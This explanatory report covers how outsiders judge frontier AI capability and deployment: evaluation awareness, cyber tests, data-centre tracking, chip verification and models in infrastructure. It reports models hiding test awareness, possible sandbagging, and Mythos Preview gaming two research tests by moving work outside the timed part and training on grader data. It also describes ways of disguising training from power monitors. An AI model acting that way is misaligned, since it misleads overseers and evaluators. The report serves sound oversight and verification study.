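A two-point gain in ability raises the success rate from 50% to 88% if ability started equal to the task's difficulty, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% if it started five points above. A reader would see a large improvement in the first case and almost none in the second.

Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks and treat failure as evidence that they couldn't greatly speed up AI research. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds across that set, so the tasks could no longer provide this evidence. Anthropic then looked at the trend in its models' overall scores, but its estimate of how much progress had sped up ranged from a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. The company admitted it was relying more and more on subjective judgement.

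### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may mention this in its written reasoning, where testers can see it, or it may recognise the test without writing anything about it. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports on attempts to measure this unspoken awareness and to suppress the model's internal representations of it. Anthropic also examines whether the model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

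A model that deliberately underperforms on a capability test is more capable than its score suggests, so the score is still a minimum. Tests of behaviour are more misleading, because a model that recognises them may seem safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 10% of similar situations when it thinks nobody is testing it. Testers will see it misbehave 2% of the time, a fifth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the 2% figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

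Developers do revise their risk assessments when events contradict them. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". In September 2026 it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### One model, different safeguards

Customers can test a public model, but in the most dangerous subjects they are largely testing its safeguards. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two products in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) share one underlying model. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. A customer who found Fable 5.2 unhelpful with hacking would learn very little about what the underlying model can do.

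Fable 5's filters passed questions to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Most customers therefore see the model's full ability in everyday work, and public tests of coding or mathematics are much more informative than public tests of hacking.

Safeguards can even make a stronger model look weaker to customers. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside company Irregular, found that success on its easy hacking tasks had risen from 14% to 63%. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers higher-risk, so two customers can get different results from the same model.

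### The AI Security Institute's test of Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the top level on the company's scale of hacking ability. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. Irregular's test results were ambiguous. Astra completed 30% of the medium tasks, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones.

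In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided clearer evidence. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview first beat in April, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute concluded that both Astra models could break into a better-protected network without human help, and that hacking ability had advanced rapidly since April.

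Twelve successes in a row could still involve some luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so the real rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. The attack was also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute.

The test conditions differed from a real attack in three ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies more to OpenAI's own staff, or to someone who stole the weights, than to a customer. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the scores don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Nobody was defending the simulated network, whereas a large company might have a security team that noticed the intrusion and stopped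 it. An error in the setup also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

The last two conditions made the task easier, so the result shows a minimum capability only against networks that nobody is watching and that the attacker can already partly enter. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed every time, the access alone can't explain Astra's success. But Astra might have needed the access as well as its greater ability, and only new runs without the error would show whether it did.

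The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). It can still use Zero Energy to compare weaker models, but no longer to measure how much the next model's success rate has improved on Astra's. When the institute published the result, the public had been using GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, for almost three months.

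### Good scores, poor scores and missing scores

A good score shows that a model has an ability, provided that the model didn't cheat. Mythos Preview cheated in two of Anthropic's research tests. In one it moved the work outside the part that the test timed, and in the other it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic checks the records of its tests and excluded those attempts, but readers of a less careful report would see only the high score. Unpublished tasks are safer because a model can't have seen the answers in training. In one test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

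Even a genuine high score may overstate how useful a model is outside the test. Mythos Preview did very well on well-defined research tasks, yet Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In one ordinary working session, the user found four errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, some of them after asking it to check its facts.

A poor score is much weaker evidence. If a model fails 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same reasoning as for Astra's 12 successes. A poor score is convincing only if the testers removed the safeguards, used good tools, gave the model a large budget and had reason to think that it wasn't holding back. Poor scores also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Free Systems dates to July 2026, never broke into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which it dates to September,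 succeeded in every completed run.

A score can be missing from a report for several reasons. Anthropic left some biology tests out of the Mythos Preview system card because an earlier model had already saturated them, so in those cases a missing score was a sign of high ability. Another company may have skipped a test, disliked the result or considered it too sensitive to publish. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the company explains the omission, and most unreleased models have no system card where it could do so.

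## How to find out where models run

Even a model that no report mentions has to run on physical machines. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, so outsiders can find many of them without the owners' help. Finding out which building runs a particular model is much harder and usually takes help from the developer, the landlord or the chipmaker.

### Four kinds of host

Epoch AI publishes size estimates for 96 AI data centres. They include Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, and a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Some models run on classified government systems. In June 2025, Anthropic announced that US national security agencies were using Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for classified work. Other models run on customers' own machines. Researchers ran their own copy of Google's Gemma 4, whose weights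 are public, for *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies' study of online AI services.

| Where the model runs | Example | Who outside the developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data centre | Colossus 2 | Anyone can learn that the site exists and roughly how big it is |
| A rented cloud | New Carlisle | The cloud company knows who rents which machines; the public knows only what the companies disclose |
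| A government or classified cloud | Claude Gov | The agencies, and contractors with security clearance |
| A customer's own machines | Gemma 4 | The owner of the machine, and usually nobody else |

A developer can train a model at one site and serve it from several others. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions. A customer who buys access to a model may be able to choose the region, but doesn't normally learn which building the answers come from.

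Users can also be in a different country from the chips. In November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop people from getting around American export controls by renting chips in a third country. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Malaysia already has the fifth-largest site by power on Epoch AI's list.

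### Finding large sites from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a news report, a company statement or another database, then studies satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers found a large area of newly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Images taken over months also show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

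Permits add details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owner normally needs an air quality permit, which lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that this match is becoming less reliable at the largest sites.

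The cooling equipment gives another estimate, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of one cooling unit from its type and features such as the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers and their networks. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

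Other estimates are less exact. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying a cooling system can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's list is missing many sites. Epoch estimated that on 3 December 2026 the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW attract less attention, and some countries publish few permits. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. The research company SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its model to companies and does not publish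 it, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### From megawatts to chips

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, shows how to get from power to computing capacity. Epoch AI puts its IT power at 824 MW. Suppose that all the AI chips there are Nvidia B200s in GB200 NVL72 servers. Nvidia's specifications give each chip a power of 1,200 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. The number of chips is then

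824,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 395,000.

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in training, so the site's peak is

395,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²¹ operations a second.

Epoch AI expresses a site's capacity as the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match it. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Abilene is equivalent to about one million H100s. Epoch AI's figure is 1,019,000. This agreement confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence of the site's capacity, because the calculation starts from Epoch AI's estimate of its power. If that estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could have anywhere from about 280,000 to 550,000 installed chips.

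These figures are consistent with either training a model or running one for customers. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, but at 40% of it, the site would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes two. For a model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token, Abilene could therefore train on about 23 trillion tokens a day or process about 68 trillion for customers. The real figure for customers would be lower, because chips work less efficiently when they generate answers one token at a time.

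Satellite images would show the same buildings and fans in either case. Thermal images from a drone can help show that a site is operating, but not what it is doing. Epoch AI also can't always tell which company is using a site, or how much of it, because rental agreements are often secret.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Customers of an online service can't see the machines, but they can test whether the answers come from the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might, deliberately or by mistake, substitute a smaller model from the same family, a modified version, or a different company's model.

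Gao and colleagues developed an early statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. A similarity score counts the positions at which two answers match. The tester then calculates

D = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

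If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, D should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of Meta's published weights. These providers may not have cheated, because compressing the model or adjusting its settings can also change the answers.

A dishonest provider might also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test meant to make this harder. For each prompt, the tester ranks one answer from the service among many from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank. If its answers cluster at particular ranks over many prompts, the models probably differ.

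*API-TAIL* addresses both honest differences in settings and providers that swap only some of the answers. It starts from surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the trusted copy considers each token in an answer. The score for a whole answer is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

The tester adjusts the copy's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of a provider's ordinary settings. Answers from a different model tend to remain surprising after the adjustment, so the tester counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with a threshold based on many legitimate configurations.

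The researchers tried this on 26 services that they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated providers that swapped 10% of their answers. With 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. One test cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip. In the main comparison, which API-TAIL's own developers ran, adapted versions of the 2024 and 2025 tests detected none of the swaps.

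The new test can also fail to tell similar models apart. With ordinary user settings, it never detected a 10% swap to the previous version of the Chinese model Qwen when the developer's own platform served that version, but it detected 69% of such swaps when another company did. The test's success therefore depends heavily on the provider's settings.

The main obstacle to testing frontier models this way is that the tester needs the weights. Outsiders can check a service that claims to run Gemma, but they have no trusted copy of Claude or GPT. For example, they couldn't use this method to check how often Fable 5 really passes questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. None of these tests locates the machine or works on unreleased models.

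### Remote attestation

With the owner's cooperation, the chips themselves can supply evidence. Remote attestation produces a signed statement from a chip that lets a distant party verify what software it is running. Nvidia offers a limited form of this in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. Nvidia describes the process:

1. A small program on the server collects measurements from the chip.
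2. The chip signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the chip's firmware (its built-in software), and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence is free and generally available, but attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and its newer Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor Hopper chips, which include the H100, but cannot attest them.

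A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the configuration Nvidia checks. It does not identify the AI model or the customer, and the check does not cover chips whose owners never installed the program. An outsider also has to trust Nvidia, which makes the chip, sets the reference values and judges the result.

The signature can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to impersonate the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes stronger physical protection for the key, which would require new hardware.

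### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2 = 1,500 km.

Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre, so over a fibre connection the limit is about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment at each end takes time to respond.

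A fast reply can rule out distant places, but a slow one proves very little, since the signal may have taken a long route or been delayed by a busy network. For example, a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A 40-millisecond reply could come from Singapore or Hainan. Replies to several servers narrow down the area, so the method works best with a dense network of them.

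*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. That is little compared with the cost of the chips. Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the method for the H100, and the paper includes the method among those that the United States could introduce in about a year.

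They also describe how it could fail. A verifier who assumes ordinary internet speeds could place a chip too close to the landmark if the chip's owner had an unusually fast private connection. Using the speed of light avoids this error but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. A stolen key is more serious, because a machine near the landmark could use it to reply in place of a chip on another continent. Someone who controlled a landmark could also falsify the measurements.

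The method can't locate a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or in transit. It also doesn't show who is using the chip. Some owners may object to revealing even an approximate position, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip could measure its own distance from the landmarks and disclose only that it was in a permitted area.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

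Nvidia has moved from offering location checks to requiring them of some customers. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia then presented the monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, as optional. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require the service at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

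Martin reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 chips, about a quarter of the number calculated above for Abilene alone. Nvidia will also keep checking in person that products remain where it shipped them. The reports go to Nvidia and its customers, so the public won't necessarily learn more.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By 9 December it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill but was expected to within days.

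In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require its own location software is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible.

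The draft law would allow checks by inspection, company statement or signal delay. Outsiders could verify little of what the companies state. Inspections can provide strong evidence, but smugglers may try to fool the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors alleged that replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for equipment already sent to China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works.

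They also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within a day or two, perhaps to an American embassy. If an owner had diverted 5% of its chips, a random request for 50 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The owner would briefly lose the use of a few chips. But the government would need a central register of chips and their owners, and secure storage and trained staff at each participating embassy.

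All these measures are meant to keep exported chips out of places such as China. Outsiders would learn little from them about where OpenAI or Anthropic runs an unreleased model in the United States.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Proposals to verify workloads aim to establish what jobs chips are carrying out, which satellite images cannot show. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three levels of detail. Compute accounting measures how much work a chip does. Workload classification identifies the kind of job, such as training. Detailed verification would let a company prove particular facts about a job without revealing its code or data.

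Researchers have made the most measurable progress in classifying workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power that a single Nvidia H200 drew while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector still identified at least 99% of the training disguised in three of these ways.

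*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes putting a meter on a cable that supplies a whole site, rather than a probe on every chip, which would be impractical in a large data centre. About once a second, the chips in a large training run calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

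In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence over time. They compare each period with 5,000 simulated periods without a large training run and calculate p, roughly the share that look at least as suspicious. The evidence from that period is

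e = 1 / (2√p).

The detector multiplies these values and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A typical period, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by about 0.7. A period more suspicious than all 5,000 comparisons multiplies it by about 35, so two of these at the start would trigger an alarm. The rule should keep the chance of ever falsely accusing a site to about one in 1,000, provided that the simulated periods resemble the site's normal operation.

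Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might hide a training run. The most effective hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. When the researchers trained a small model of 30 million parameters this way, it needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. An increase that large would be a heavy burden for a frontier lab, but the figure could be quite different at full scale.

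The equipment is simple, but it must be faster than an ordinary electricity meter, taking at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third, so a power company's hourly records would be useless. Someone independent would also have to install the meter and protect it from tampering.

The biggest weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real AI data centre. Other jobs with a regular rhythm could cause false alarms, including some kinds of inference that process requests in large batches. Energy storage could smooth out the rhythm before it reached the meter, and a site might install storage just to avoid disturbing the grid. A second meter closer to the chips could avoid the smoothing but would require more access.

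Even a perfect classifier would not reveal heavy internal use of an unreleased model from the power reading, because inference for a lab's own researchers is the same kind of job as inference for paying customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests matching chip activity to recorded signatures of particular models on particular hardware. This might confirm that a site was running a model the company had declared, but someone would need access to the code to record a signature for each new type of workload. The signature would also look much the same whether the model was answering questions about sport or cybersecurity.

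A protected part of a chip might sign a hash of the weights the chip had loaded. An auditor could then compare it with the hash of a declared model. Under another proposal, developers would save snapshots of the weights during training so that a verifier could later check whether the run matched the company's description. Both methods depend on the developer's cooperation, and the record would be complete only if every relevant chip had the secure hardware.

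Cloud companies already hold simpler evidence in their records of how much capacity each customer rents. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing these records, and rate such audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. An audit could show, for example, that a lab had rented 100,000 chips at a particular site. To find out which model was running on them, the auditor would still need the lab's records or a reliable signature from the chips.

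## Whether frontier models are already inside critical infrastructure

An auditor could know which model was running on a lab's chips and still not know whether a hospital or a power company depended on it. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and communications. People who say that AI is already inside critical infrastructure may mean any of four things.

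| Meaning | What the model does | If the developer withdrew the model |
|---|---|---|
| Office use | Helps an operator's staff to write, search and analyse | Staff would work more slowly or switch to another model |
| Operational technology | Advises or controls the computers that run pumps, turbines and switches | Operators would have to run the equipment another way, perhaps by hand |
| A supplier's product | Works within software the operator bought, perhaps without the operator knowing | A feature would stop, and the operator might not know why |
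| Code | Wrote or repaired the software the operator runs | The software would keep running, along with any mistakes the model had made |

Customers can lose access to frontier models, as they did on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers did not get them back until 1 July. The public evidence of frontier models in critical infrastructure is fairly good for office use and code, patchy for suppliers' products and thin for operational technology.

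### Offices and control rooms

Finance has the clearest cases of office use. CNBC reported in September 2025 that JPMorgan Chase's internal assistant, LLM Suite, ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 250,000 employees had access, and roughly half used it daily. Daily-use figures are much better evidence than a sales announcement, because a company can buy a tool that hardly anyone uses.

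Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published in May, describes a bank using Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, in its operations. The model helped the bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic did not name the bank, so outsiders can't ask it how much the model contributed.

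Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California use a specialised generative AI tool from a small company, Atomic Canyon, to search technical and regulatory documents. Headlines about AI in a nuclear plant are therefore accurate, but the tool plays no part in controlling the reactor.

Evidence about operational technology is often just an announcement. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator was about to test Genie, generative AI software from OATI, for managing power outages. Genie would first read and sort outage reports, which engineers would otherwise do. A planned test like this doesn't show that a frontier model is controlling a grid, or even advising its operators.

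The best-documented case of a frontier model advising on physical operations is military. In March 2026, CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cited a source familiar with Claude's military work, who said that Claude's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was using AI to help process about a thousand potential targets a day, and that a human was still involved in the decisions.

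The memo in that article covers the removal of Claude from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, among others. This does not show that Claude was running in all of them, because an order to remove a model from every system has to cover the sensitive ones whether or not the model is there.

### Models inside other companies' products

The US military also used Claude through software from the data company Palantir, an Anthropic partner, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In this case, the Pentagon knew that the software included Claude.

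Hospitals have a similar arrangement. Epic, which makes records software for many American hospitals, offers a feature that uses an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud to draft replies to patients' messages. UC San Diego Health was one of the first to use it. A hospital that turns on the feature can find out whose model the feature uses, but the hospital's contract is with Epic, which can change the model.

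The model in use is harder to track in general office software. Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models in its Copilot assistant in September 2025, alongside OpenAI's. A water company that bought Copilot when it contained only OpenAI's models would still list only Microsoft as the supplier.

In all of these cases, somebody disclosed the model. Cases in which an operator does not know that a product contains a model will not appear in a list of documented examples, so a short list is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

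### Project Glasswing

The fourth meaning has the most detailed public record. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) named 11 outside organisations at the launch, including Apple, Cisco, Google, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others also got access. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that no regulator made Anthropic limit access this way. A private company therefore decided which operators and suppliers would get a head start over attackers.

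After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The May report describes the steps:

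1. The model reports a possible flaw and estimates how serious it is.
2. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity.
3. They check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the people who maintain the software.
4. The maintainers write and publish a patch, which users then have to install.

The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. If the flaws they checked were typical, the full set should contain about

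6,202 × 1,094/1,752 ≈ 3,900

serious flaws. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

In the open-source work, volunteers usually wrote the patches for the flaws the model found. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June 2026, reports that many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. The partners maintain software that many other organisations run, so code that an unreleased model wrote has very probably reached some infrastructure operators. The post does not identify the patches or the operators.

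An operator would have trouble finding out whether a model had helped patch its software. Ten of the 75 open-source patches had no public security notice, and nobody has to mention in a notice that a model found the flaw or wrote the fix. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details in May, because software companies normally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update first. This justifies delaying disclosure of which systems a model has changed, but not withholding it permanently.

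In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people, but didn't name any of them in its post. The 11 organisations named at the launch make up only about one in twenty of the roughly 200 in the programme, though some others have since identified themselves. The June post announced access, which new members would get only after meeting security requirements, so it doesn't show that a water company was using the model, let alone that the model was operating pumps.

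### The Pentagon's search for Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to remove Anthropic's model Claude from its defence systems, but first had to find out where it was being used. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in an April order that the Defense Department had used Claude in various military operations since 2024. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign companies such as Huawei.

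When the department made the threat, it did not know how much it relied on Claude. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) says officials were reportedly asking military commands how much they used it. The number of models on classified networks was also unclear. Axios reported on 25 February that Claude was the only one, while Defense One reported a day later that it was one of two, and the only frontier model.

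Also on 25 February, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how far they relied on Claude. A Boeing spokesperson told Axios that the company's defence division had no active contracts with Anthropic, though it could still have been using Claude through another supplier's product. Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language model vendor, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that Lockheed could replace Claude, but does not show where the company was using it.

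Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude. Only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption, for critical work with no viable alternative. A second memo restarted the 180 days on 2 April, which moved the deadline to 29 September.

On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and report back by 1 August, 155 days after Hegseth's announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Software companies often build on each other's services, so a contractor may not be able to tell that an application relies on Claude. Contractors reported their own use through an online form, which would have omitted any use they had missed.

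Hidden dependence caused only some of the delay. The Air Force took seven weeks to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Officials also kept changing what the ban covered. Hegseth at first forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and the government later narrowed the ban to their work on defence contracts. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* advised contractors to look for Claude inside third-party platforms as well as in their own direct use.

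The government's lawyers described the designation to the court much more narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said it applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular project. Under their reading, a contractor could comply fully and still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department forbade it by some other means. The request in the laboratory's notice was much broader, covering every Anthropic product and service.

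People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that replacing Claude would take an estimated three months to more than a year. Operators would have had to change how they fed data into the models, work out how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and test the replacements. These estimates are rough because they came from unnamed sources before the department had a full count.

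The legal dispute over the ban continues. In August a California court ruled against the government. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of reasons for the ban "slim", and *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge considered the designation unlawful retaliation. But *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the government's action on 25 September and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The courts were deciding whether the government had the authority to exclude Anthropic, not how much the government depended on Claude.

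An electricity regulator that wanted to find every frontier model in its sector would have a harder job than the Pentagon had in its search. The Pentagon was looking for one company's products, was a direct customer, and could threaten contractors with the loss of their contracts.

### What a search of the registers would miss

Several governments have tried to record where organisations use AI. In the United States, each federal agency has to publish an inventory of its AI uses every year. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. But the White House's rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, so the Pentagon could not have used the inventories to answer its question about Claude. The 2020 executive order that created the inventories also excluded AI embedded in ordinary commercial products such as word processors, where a model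 is easiest to overlook.

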